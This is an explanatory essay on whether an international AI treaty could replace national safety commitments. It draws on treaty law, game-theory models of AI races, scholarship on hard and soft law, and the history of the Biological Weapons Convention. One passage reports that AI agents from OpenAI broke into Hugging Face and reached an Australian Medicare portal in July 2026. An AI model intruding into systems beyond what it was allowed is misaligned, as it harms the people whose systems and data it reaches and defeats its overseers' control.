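# Can an international AI treaty replace national safety commitments?

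## What treaties and national commitments are, and what replacing one with the other would mean

A state can limit dangerous work on artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. It can make a national commitment, restraining itself through its own statements, policies and laws without requiring the same of anyone else. Or it can join a treaty, a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Both approaches have advocates for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the technology leaders' own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. Persuasion's opinion piece *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026) went further and dismissed testing before deployment and export controls as far too little.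 By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said that much AI regulation will be domestic, though the world also needs international rules.

If the United States, China and the other states with leading AI developers signed an AI treaty, could they repeal their own safety rules? If each of them already had good rules, would a treaty add anything? The answers depend a good deal on which rules and which treaty are meant, since people use "commitment" for everything from a line in a speech to a statute with fines.

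### From a speech to a statute

The least binding instrument is the national statement, a public declaration of policy with no domestic law behind it. For example, a minister might announce that the country's laboratories will not train models above a certain size, and a successor could drop that policy in another speech. However, the International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, concluded from cases such as the International Court of Justice's 1974 Nuclear Tests judgments that a public declaration can be legally binding if a competent authority makes it in clear and specific terms and shows the will to take on an obligation.

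The executive carries out a national policy it has announced by instructing its own agencies, for instance through an executive order. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI mostly required agencies to prepare assessments and recommendations, and the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time that robust regulation would need Congress. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2026 his administration issued its own order, which set up voluntary reviews of AI models before deployment, as Persuasion reported.

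National law binds companies and people inside the state, and regulators and courts can enforce it. China's Generative AI Measures, in force since August 2023, restrict what chatbots may produce. A law is harder to undo than a speech, but the state that made it can still loosen or repeal it. The Carnegie Endowment reported that by March 2024 Chinese policymakers had relaxed some of their AI rules and how they enforced them, for fear of stifling the industry.

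Any of these instruments can include a moratorium or a conditional commitment. A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, which the declaring state can usually end on its own. A conditional commitment applies only if the others it names do the same.

### Promises between states

A political commitment is a promise that states make to each other, or endorse together, without intending it to be legally binding. An example is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. A treaty is legally binding, but the two can be hard to tell apart, and the International Law Commission is still working on how to distinguish them. The draft conclusions it provisionally adopted in 2026, reproduced in Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, define a non-binding agreement as a written one that "does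 not create any rights or obligations" under international law.

Whether an international text is legally binding depends on what the participants jointly intended, as Fife (2026), chair of the drafting committee, explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. The title is only weak evidence of that intention. If governments call a text a memorandum of understanding, a court will still examine the rest of it, as the International Court of Justice did with one between Somalia and Kenya. Even a clause declaring the text non-binding is only "normally sufficient", because other provisions may contradict it. A government that wants the flexibility of a political commitment therefore has to make the whole text consistent with that intention, and one that wants a treaty cannot rely on a formal title.

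A company's voluntary pledge is not one of these instruments, even when a government organizes it. The commission excluded private entities from its topic. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not have the force of law or of an executive order, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* pointed out.

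People often order these instruments by legal weight: statement, policy, law, political commitment, treaty. The order is useful for separating promises a state makes on its own account from promises it makes to others, but it isn't a scale of strength. A statute with fines constrains an AI company far more than a political commitment does. But if the legislature repeals the statute, no foreign government can claim that the repeal alone broke a duty owed to it.

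### How a treaty takes hold, and how a state gets out

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the rules on treaties. Much of it codifies custom that also binds states that never joined the convention, according to LegaCarta's treaty database entry, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

A state first signs a treaty, which usually commits it to little. A treaty can make signature alone binding, but many also require ratification, the formal act by which a signatory accepts the treaty as binding. Governments often need their parliament's approval to ratify. Between signing and ratifying, a state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. When ratifying, a state may also enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies particular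 provisions for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

The treaty must then enter into force. Its text usually sets the condition, such as a number of ratifications. If the text sets no condition and the negotiators have agreed nothing else, every negotiating state must first consent. An AI treaty drafted by ten states on those terms would bind none of them until all ten had consented. Treaties also do not normally apply retroactively. On a plain reading of the convention, a new limit on training would not cover a training run that ended the week before entry into force, though a rule on the use of models could still cover the finished model, since its use continues.

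States that signed a treaty and immediately repealed their safety rules would probably have neither in force for months or years. The duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose might hinder the repeal, but it is a much weaker protection than a law that a regulator can enforce.

Once the treaty is in force, the parties must carry it out in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). A party may not use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. If its parliament refuses to pass the necessary law, or later repeals it, the state is still in breach.

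A treaty binds states, but in most countries with frontier AI, companies train the models. To keep its word, a state therefore needs implementing law, the domestic law through which it carries out its treaty duties. That law has to give someone the power to license a developer, inspect a data centre or impose a fine. Courts in some countries apply certain treaty provisions directly, but they cannot staff an inspectorate. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore require a state to have rules but leave it to write most of them.

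A treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents expressly and in writing. The only exception in the Vienna Convention is that a treaty rule may slowly become customary law, which would then bind outside states too. An agreement between the United States, China and the European Union would therefore place no legal duty on a fourth government that invited developers to train their models in its territory.

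A party can leave, though only on set terms. Most of these terms will be in the treaty itself. Where a treaty has no exit clause, a party has no right to withdraw at all unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then it must give at least twelve months' notice. Two further grounds could matter for AI:

- A material breach by one party, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, can free the others to respond. In a treaty with many parties, any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A cap on training runs would plausibly be a treaty of that sort, because one cheat would alter everyone's reasons for holding back.
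- A fundamental change of circumstances can justify withdrawal, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A government that wanted out because AI had advanced quickly would have a poor case. It would be hard to argue that the authors of an AI treaty had not foreseen rapid progress.

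A party that relies on either ground must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If the dispute continues, the convention provides for conciliation but does not give a court compulsory jurisdiction over disputes of this kind. No police force enforces these rules, and a determined government can break a treaty. Still, leaving a treaty lawfully takes time and happens in the open, so other states get a warning that they would not get if a government quietly dropped a commitment made in a speech.

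### What it would take for one to replace the other

One instrument is a substitute for another if it serves all the same functions well enough that states could drop the other without loss. It is a complement if it serves functions the other does not, or makes the other work better. The standard for a substitute is deliberately demanding because a state that repeals a rule loses everything the rule did, including functions nobody had considered. Six functions account for most of what limits on dangerous technology do.

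1. Govern conduct at home. Under a licensing law a regulator can stop a company from releasing a model, whereas a treaty can at most oblige the state to have such a law. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, looked for this function below the national level, and argued that unless Congress acts on AI, the individual American states have an opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens.
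2. Reassure rivals. A government can more easily afford to slow its own developers if it has grounds to believe that its main competitor is slowing down too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argued that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China, which leaves open how each would come to trust that the restraint is mutual.
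3. Reach states that would not act alone. A country that would never cap its developers while others raced ahead might accept a cap that fell on everyone. No state can bring this about by its own declaration, which, as the International Law Commission put it, creates no obligation for other states unless they clearly accept one.
4. Allow checking. Verification is the means by which one party checks that another keeps the rules, and a treaty can give foreign inspectors a right of entry to a data centre that they would otherwise have to ask for as a favour. The development of frontier models lends itself to limits that outsiders can verify and audit, according to Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*.
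5. Outlast a change of government. Biden's executive order did not survive the next inauguration, while a new president who inherits a treaty must leave it on its terms or break it in public.
6. Start quickly. An executive can issue an order within weeks, but the Carnegie Endowment judged the negotiation and ratification of treaties so painstaking that for many AI issues they would be impossible in the short and medium term.

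One instrument cannot fully replace another if it fails to perform even one of the other's functions. It may still be useful, and the answer can differ from one pair of instruments to the next. For example, a treaty in force might make a national statement on the same subject redundant but leave national law indispensable. The answer also depends on the technology being regulated. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law journal essay, leaves open whether treaties could or should regulate something as ubiquitous as AI. It favours narrower regimes for particular problems of cooperation, such as autonomous weapons.

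That is a reason to apply the test to particular cases, asking in each what the world would lose without the treaty and what it would lose without the national commitments.

General international law already applies to AI wherever it is relevant to what a state does, as an analysis in Just Security pointed out. The International Court of Justice has affirmed that the prohibition on the use of force and the law of armed conflict cover all weapons, whatever the technology behind them. Removing an AI treaty would therefore remove only what the treaty adds to existing law.

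If national commitments included the laws that implement a treaty, no treaty that needs such laws could ever replace them. This section therefore considers only commitments that a state made without a treaty requiring it to, whether they came years before the treaty or go beyond what it requires. A state could lawfully drop these on the day the treaty enters into force, and the question is whether anyone would be less safe if it did.

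Nobody can rerun history without a treaty or without a national commitment, so the answers will rest on inference. The best evidence comes from states that had one without the other, and from what governments did when a treaty failed to enter into force or a moratorium ended.

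## The arguments in both directions

Even if a government's promise cannot replace a treaty, the treaty may not be able to replace that government's laws. The two claims need separate arguments, and both rest on premises about how states behave, all of which are open to dispute.

### Why national statements might not replace a treaty

A government's rules apply to developers in its own territory, but an AI system running in one country can do harm in another. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) traced the attack to the company's own agents. OpenAI's agents also reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian case is the better example of harm across borders, because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. Australia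 could try to punish an intrusion afterwards, but its own rules could not have prevented this one, because it had no say in how a Californian company ran its agents.

Cross-border harm proves that outsiders have an interest in a country's rules, but not that the rules must be international. If the United States licensed its developers strictly, Australians would be safer with or without a treaty. Without one, however, they would have no claim against the United States if it stopped doing so.

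States might well stop being cautious, because each state's caution depends on what it expects of its rivals. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) names competition with China as one force behind the American turn away from regulation. A congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach superhuman AI first. In July 2025, at an event called "Winning the AI Race", President Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres. France changed its position faster than the United States did. It had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but eighteen months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, so that European companies could compete in what the three governments called the global race of AI.

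Companies face a similar pressure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Unlike a company, a government can impose the same pause on every developer in its territory, and then it has only foreign competition to fear.

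Governments may also cite rivals to justify what they already wanted to do. Kraus gave several other reasons for the retreat, including industry lobbying, AI's growing revenues and the Trump administration's dislike of foreign technology rules. A co-founder of Mistral, the French AI company that stood to gain from lighter rules, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs. If lobbying explains most of the change, a promise of restraint from Beijing would not reverse it.

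Foreign governments also find national statements hard to check, and the government that made one can easily drop it. The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. In 2025 it became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A treaty gives a leader some protection against such reversals. *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, explained that an American president might choose the form of agreement that most limits presidential discretion because the president will leave office in four or eight years and wants the commitment to last under a successor.

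Like national commitments, treaties don't always survive a change of government. In his first term, Trump withdrew or moved to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement and the Open Skies Treaty, among others. A treaty without inspections is also no easier to check than a speech. *Treaties and Soft Law Stories, A Reply to Raustiala* (Opinio Juris, 2008) pointed out that domestic law is usually backed by the possibility of coercion, while international law rarely is. The objection that national commitments are hard to check and easy to revoke is therefore strong against speeches but much weaker against laws.

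National commitments and treaties both cover only willing states, but exchanging restraint for restraint can make more states willing. Völkerrechtsblog's *Response* (2021) described a "paradox of commitment", in which states can increase their power only by accepting reciprocal restraints on their freedom of action. Two governments could attempt this exchange without a treaty by each announcing that it will be careful if the other is. Whether that would work depends on how much each would lose if the other were lying.

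### A two-state example

Suppose two states each choose whether to develop frontier AI carefully or fast, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows three versions of this situation, with their names in game theory. The numbers are illustrative and represent how good each outcome is for a state. Only their relative size matters.

| Version | Both careful | Both fast | Careful alone | Fast alone | When caution pays |
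|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 each | 2 each | 0 | 3 | If the rival is likely enough to be careful |
| Prisoners' dilemma | 4 each | 2 each | 0 | 5 | Only if speed carries a large enough penalty |
| Harmony game | 4 each | 2 each | 3 | 3 | Always |

In the assurance game, p is the chance that the rival is careful. A careful state gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it averages 4p. A fast state averages 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. A careful state does better on average only when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must exceed 2/3.

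If p, the probability that the rival will be careful, is 0.5, caution is worth 2 and speed 2.5. Suppose the rival's president declares that her country will be careful, and p rises to 0.6. Caution is then worth 2.4 and speed 2.6, so the state still chooses speed. If inspectors can verify the rival's conduct and p rises to 0.8, caution is worth 3.2 and speed 2.8, so the state slows down. Between states that already trust each other somewhat, a declaration could be enough, because a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 would make caution worth more than speed.

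Declarations may move p only a little, because even a state that intends to go fast gains by promising caution, and its rival knows this. Such a state gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival is fast.

In the prisoners' dilemma, going fast alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner gains a lasting military or economic advantage. If p is the probability that the rival is cautious, going fast yields an average of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That is 2 − p more than caution yields, so going fast is better whatever the value of p. Even a state certain of its rival's caution would gain 1 by going fast, so reassurance alone can't solve the problem.

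Speed must carry an expected penalty, meaning the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction, of more than 2 − p. If p is 0.8, the threshold is 1.2. The sanction would then have to be greater than 2.4 if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, but only a little over 1.3 if it is 90 per cent. Good verification therefore allows milder sanctions. A moderate penalty also makes trust useful again, because with an expected penalty of 1.5, caution is the better choice whenever p is above 0.5.

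In the harmony game, caution yields 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, and speed yields 2 + p. Caution is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so each state will regulate for its own sake. A treaty would add nothing to either state's incentives, although a third country harmed by their systems might still want one.

### Which game AI resembles

Different AI rules probably belong to different games. According to Kraus, American states have kept passing AI laws without waiting for China, including 18 new laws in California and a bill on mental health chatbots in Utah. The benefits of such laws stay mostly at home, and the laws put a country at little disadvantage in any race, as in the harmony game. France's reversal, by contrast, concerned general-purpose models, where a strict rule might hold back a national champion. On limits to frontier development, governments at least talk as though being the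 only careful country were the worst outcome.

That is true of both the assurance game and the prisoners' dilemma, so race rhetoric can't be used to tell them apart. Only in the assurance game would a government that knew its rival was being careful slow down too. No leading AI state has been in that position, so nobody has been able to observe what one would do. Martin and Kelly's claim that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both Washington and Beijing fits the assurance game. Anthropic's revised policy also fits it slightly better than the dilemma, since the company tied its willingness to pause to its position relative to competitors instead of ruling out a pause altogether. But this is one company's policy, and a company may not follow the policy it writes.

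Much depends on how long a lead would last. If the first state to build a much more capable system could keep its advantage for decades, going fast alone would be worth far more than 3. If rivals could copy the system within months, going fast alone would be worth less, and the damage from a careless race would count for more. Governments also act on what they believe about this, so two states actually in an assurance game will race if both think it is a prisoners' dilemma.

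### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a more detailed version of the race, in which two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. A safe developer takes precautions that lower its payoff in each round, and it advances at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and advances at a higher speed, s, but if it wins, there is a probability r that a disaster wipes out everything it has gained.

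Two unsafe developers work s times as fast as two safe ones, but they lose their gains to a disaster with probability r. The pair does better by racing if s(1 − r) is greater than 1, which means that r is below 1 − 1/s. The developers choose safety on their own only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). Between those values, both race even though both would do better if both were safe. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, this dilemma covers disaster risks from about 33 to 78 per cent.

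Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be safe before the race began. The promise took effect only if both agreed. A developer that broke it lost speed as a punishment, while one that had never promised could cut corners freely. The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy whichever strategies were doing well:

- At low risk, most players declined to promise and raced, which in this model is the better outcome for the pair.
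- At intermediate risk, the most successful players promised, kept their word, punished cheats and raced against anyone who refused to promise.
- At high risk, players were safe without any promise.

For comparison, the researchers removed the choice and made every unsafe player liable to punishment. If punishment was effective and placed little burden on the punisher, it suppressed fast work even at low risk. If it was ineffective, much unsafe behaviour persisted in the dilemma zone. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing instead of the other player.

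Players could refuse to make the promise, but those who made it were bound to each other and could be punished for breaking it. This makes the promise more like a treaty that states may decline to join than a national statement, so the word "voluntary" in the title could mislead someone looking for an argument in favour of national statements. Han and colleagues wrote that voluntary standards need enforcement and that the enforcing institution would probably be international.

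The model also leaves out much that matters between states. It assumes players can see when someone breaks a promise. It also assumes that in a disaster the reckless developer loses its gains and nobody else is hurt, so "better for the pair" ignores bystanders such as the users of a hacked health portal. If the model included harm to bystanders, racing would be worthwhile at fewer levels of risk.

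### Why a treaty might not replace national commitments

One argument against replacing national commitments with a treaty is that treaties need national law to implement them. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for instance, requires its parties to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". McBride and Thierer (2025) quoted that clause in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* and complained that such agreements consist of aspirational principles with little clarity on how anyone could implement them.

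A law that implements a treaty might do everything a state's earlier AI laws did. The treaty can even strengthen domestic law, because the implementing law gives citizens and courts a new way to hold their government to its promises. This premise therefore does not settle whether states need commitments that no treaty requires.

Treaties also take years to negotiate, while AI models change in months. Governments can shorten the wait by agreeing on a short binding framework first and adding the detailed rules later. A national moratorium could also fill the gap until the treaty takes effect. Delays could recur after that, however, because the rules will need frequent revision. A regulator can change a testing requirement on its own authority, while treaty parties may have to negotiate again over each new kind of model.

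A more serious difficulty is that negotiations tend to settle at what the most reluctant party will accept. As Kraus noted, the United States sought exemptions for private companies before it signed the Council of Europe's convention. Private companies build most of the world's frontier models. If stricter governments then weakened their own rules to match the treaty, people would be less safe than before. Governments would not have to do this, since a treaty can set a minimum and let each party go further, and it may raise standards considerably in countries that had none. But a minimum avoids the loss of safety only if the stricter countries keep their national rules, in which case the treaty has not replaced them.

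Lastly, a treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it. National law does not bind outsiders either, in principle, but the law of a large market can influence companies anywhere that want to sell there. McBride and Thierer described how the European Union exports its digital rules in this way, a pattern known as the Brussels effect, and how some AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers as a result. The parties to a treaty could use their combined markets to influence outsiders more strongly, but they would need domestic laws on market access to do so.

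### Hard law, soft law and shallow treaties

Scholars of international law have long argued over the related choice between hard and soft law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal measured an agreement's hardness on three scales: how binding it is, how precise it is, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses their definition. A binding treaty with vague duties and no court is therefore soft on two of the three scales. The debate is about agreements between states, so it applies more to treaties and political commitments than to statutes.

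Abbott and Snidal held that hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has worse consequences. States tend to choose it when cooperation brings large gains and cheating would be tempting and harmful. They prefer soft law when agreement is hard to negotiate, for example because the facts are uncertain, the subject is politically charged or ratification at home would be difficult. Both sets of conditions apply to frontier AI. Soft law can be a step towards a treaty, but Abbott and Snidal thought it "often" preferable "on its own terms".

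Shaffer and Pollack added that states sometimes promote one instrument to undermine another, as the United States and the European Union did in their dispute over genetically modified food. They considered this most likely when powerful states disagree. A government that disliked a proposed AI treaty could sponsor a vague declaration to compete with it. Observers would then be wrong to count both texts as progress.

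Some defenders of soft law claim that states promise more when they needn't worry about enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that ambitious promises fail without enforcement. They were answering scholars they called the managerial school, who had observed that states generally keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. These scholars attributed most breaches to unclear texts, weak administrations or changes beyond a government's control, and recommended responding with consultation and technical help.

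Downs and colleagues agreed that states mostly comply with the treaties they sign, but not that this shows they would comply with demanding ones. States choose which treaties to sign, and they may mostly comply because they mostly choose treaties that require little of them. Researchers therefore need to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

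In one illustration, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. To sustain a cut of 5 per cent, each has to threaten to retaliate for two periods if the other cheats. Threats of longer retaliation support deeper cuts, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

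The historical record they assembled fits this fairly well. The second Strategic Arms Limitation agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would have allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed after the First World War, required much more and was violated many times; two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Oil tankers are a more hopeful case. Limits on how much oil ships could discharge at sea failed for more than twenty years. After 1978 the rules required separate ballast tanks instead, and ports could detain a tanker that lacked the certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was easier to check than the old one, but the penalty was also substantial.

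The evidence is mixed. Downs and colleagues admitted that the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. They suspected that the Soviet Union's political transformation explained much of this, and that the treaties were therefore shallower than they looked. They may be right, but a treaty's depth is hard to measure because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

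Later scholars tried to separate the effect of signing from the reasons for signing. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty and argued that researchers must account for the conditions that led states to accept it before they credit it with changing behaviour. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that the problem is real but disputed her statistics and her conclusion. Evidence that a treaty screens its members is not evidence that it fails to constrain them, because a treaty can attract states that already intended to comply and still keep them complying when they would rather stop.

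*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) separates an agreement's legal force from its depth, meaning how much change it requires, and from its provisions for monitoring. A binding treaty can therefore require less change than a non-binding pledge, and choosing a treaty for AI would settle only the agreement's legal force. A treaty that recorded what its parties already did under national policy might achieve perfect compliance but change very little. A deep treaty would need sanctions and would probably have fewer members, because some states would refuse the terms. Downs and colleagues raised that trade-off without claiming to know how severe it is.

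### The case against AI safety treaties

McBride and Thierer think an AI treaty would harm the United States. They argue that the country's lead in AI is part of its national security. A binding limit would therefore set the United States back more than any other party, and its competitors would use the time to catch up or overtake it.

McBride and Thierer doubt that a treaty could be enforced on those competitors. Nuclear arms control had a clear goal, and the weapons needed rare, expensive or bulky components that inspectors could look for. To check an AI system, inspectors might need deep access to models, training data and proprietary code, which governments are unlikely to grant to a rival. Even the first national AI safety institutes had trouble getting early access from companies. McBride and Thierer add that states cheat when they feel that their security is at stake.

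It is also unclear what the parties would be promising. People within a single country disagree about what a safe or fair model is, and a global definition could restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. Authoritarian governments might refuse to join, as China did with a non-binding text on military AI, or join and use the negotiations to weaken liberal norms.

In the two-state example, a treaty of this kind would slow the United States without making its rival more likely to be careful. The United States would then be careful alone, with a payoff of 0. This criticism fully applies to a treaty without verification. Current treaty proposals are more hopeful that verification is technically feasible for AI.

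Other parts of the case are weaker. States can limit something narrower, such as the computation used in a training run, without agreeing on what "aligned" means. Authoritarian states aren't the only ones that refuse to sign, since the United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the statement of the 2025 Paris AI summit. McBride and Thierer were writing in January 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when it was easier to judge that the benefits of speed outweighed its dangers.

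Their argument also offers little support for relying on national commitments instead. If China would exploit a limit that Washington accepted by treaty, it could also exploit one that Congress passed by statute. For them, the statute's advantage is that Congress could repeal it as soon as a rival pulled ahead. But a rival that knows this has less reason to slow down in return.

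## Biological weapons: a national renunciation followed by a treaty

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up the United States' biological weapons without asking any rival to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force a little over five years later and banned the weapons for all its parties. The Soviet Union was a party but secretly violated the ban on a vast scale.

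### The decision in Washington

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not making or storing them, and many of its members reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The United States had signed the protocol but not ratified it, and had built a biological arsenal since the Second World War.

In the spring of 1969 Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the chemical and biological programmes. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a set of summaries of the declassified files, describes what followed. The Pentagon was late with its contribution, so Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, extended the deadline to October. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that the American delegation would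 have considerable difficulty if the policy remained unsettled, because the General Assembly was about to debate a Soviet proposal to ban both kinds of weapon. On 30 October a committee of the National Security Council asked for seven changes to the draft study, including a clearer line between offensive and defensive research and a position on a treaty that Britain had drafted.

The review concluded that biological weapons offered no compelling military advantage. They take days to make people ill, and the weather affects where they spread. The United States could also deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. In public, Nixon spoke of the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". According to his speechwriter William Safire, he said in private that he would respond to a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

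Yet secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a mass scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a book review by the weapons analyst Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology. Tucker found it plausible that officials feared poorer countries would acquire them as a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal. On this account, Nixon renounced them partly to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons were not worth the effort. Tucker also thought the Vietnam War was a likely factor, because the United States was under heavy criticism for spraying herbicides there.

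Nixon announced his decisions on 25 November. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told agencies to stop speaking of "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two programmes separately. The change, which Laird had wanted for months, made it easier to abandon one programme and keep the other. The United States kept its chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. It renounced all biological weapons, limited its biological research to defence and began planning how to dispose of its stocks.

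The same memorandum committed the administration to support the British draft treaty and to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. The accompanying *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) described sending the protocol to the Senate as a way to reinforce American support for international constraints. Nixon (1969) likewise presented the whole package as a disarmament initiative in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*.

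The announcement did not mention toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, such as botulinum toxin. Within weeks the *New York Times* reported a dispute inside the government over whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. If they were chemical, the Pentagon could keep them. Nixon settled the matter in February 1970 by renouncing toxins as well.

The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, before any treaty required it to. But in 1975 Senate investigators learned that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against the president's order. No foreign inspector had any right to look for the toxin, and Congress found it only because senators were investigating the CIA for other reasons.

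### How the treaty came about

Britain had proposed in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more and would be slower to give up. It presented a draft convention in Geneva in the summer of 1969. The Soviet Union objected that a separate treaty would make chemical weapons look acceptable, and it kept insisting on a single ban for more than a year after Nixon's announcement.

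In March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies changed their position and submitted a draft treaty covering only biological weapons and toxins. Historians do not agree on why. The Soviet leadership wanted better relations with Washington and may have thought an agreement would be easy to reach, since the Americans had already given up the weapons and the draft included no inspections. By August the two governments had submitted identical texts.

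The joint version was weaker than the British draft, which had banned the use of biological weapons outright and provided for the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints that a state had used them. The joint version left the ban on use to the Geneva Protocol and sent complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

States began signing the convention in April 1972. According to the State Department's historians, Nixon's renunciation was supposed to prepare for Senate approval of both the Geneva Protocol and a biological weapons convention, but the Senate approved neither in his first term. Senators disagreed with the administration over whether the protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, and the convention was delayed along with it. The Senate approved both in December 1974, under Gerald Ford, and the convention entered into force in March 1975. For the five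 years and four months between Nixon's renunciation and the convention's entry into force, the renunciation was the main limit on American biological weapons.

### What the convention requires

Under Article I, a party may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also may not have weapons or equipment designed to deliver them. The ban depends on the purpose of the work because the same bacterium can be used in a vaccine or a bomb. It therefore still covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972, but violations are hard to prove because a government can always claim a peaceful purpose.

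The parties had nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. The convention has no end date, but a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, whereas Nixon's successors could have reversed his policy without explaining themselves to anyone abroad.

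Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, including those of people and companies. Nixon's order governed his own agencies, but it did not make it a crime for a private citizen to build a biological weapon. The article leaves each government to decide which measures are necessary. Britain passed a criminal law in 1974, before the convention was in force, but the United States did not pass one until 1990.

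Even a good criminal law covers only part of the problem. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five Americans (National Security Archive, 2001). The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the killer had lawful access to anthrax under the convention. Protection against someone like that depends on how a country vets its scientists and guards its laboratories.

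The convention provides for no routine inspections and has no organisation to carry them out. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) pointed to the same gap half a century after the convention. A party that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Only Russia has made such a complaint, over laboratories in Ukraine in 2022, and the Council declined to open an investigation.

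### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the states that keep the official text and receive ratifications. Around 1973, soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but worked on weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and said that the whole Soviet programme had employed some 60,000 people at its height. He also described a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Much of this comes from defectors, who may have exaggerated, but later visits to some of the sites confirmed that the programme had been enormous.

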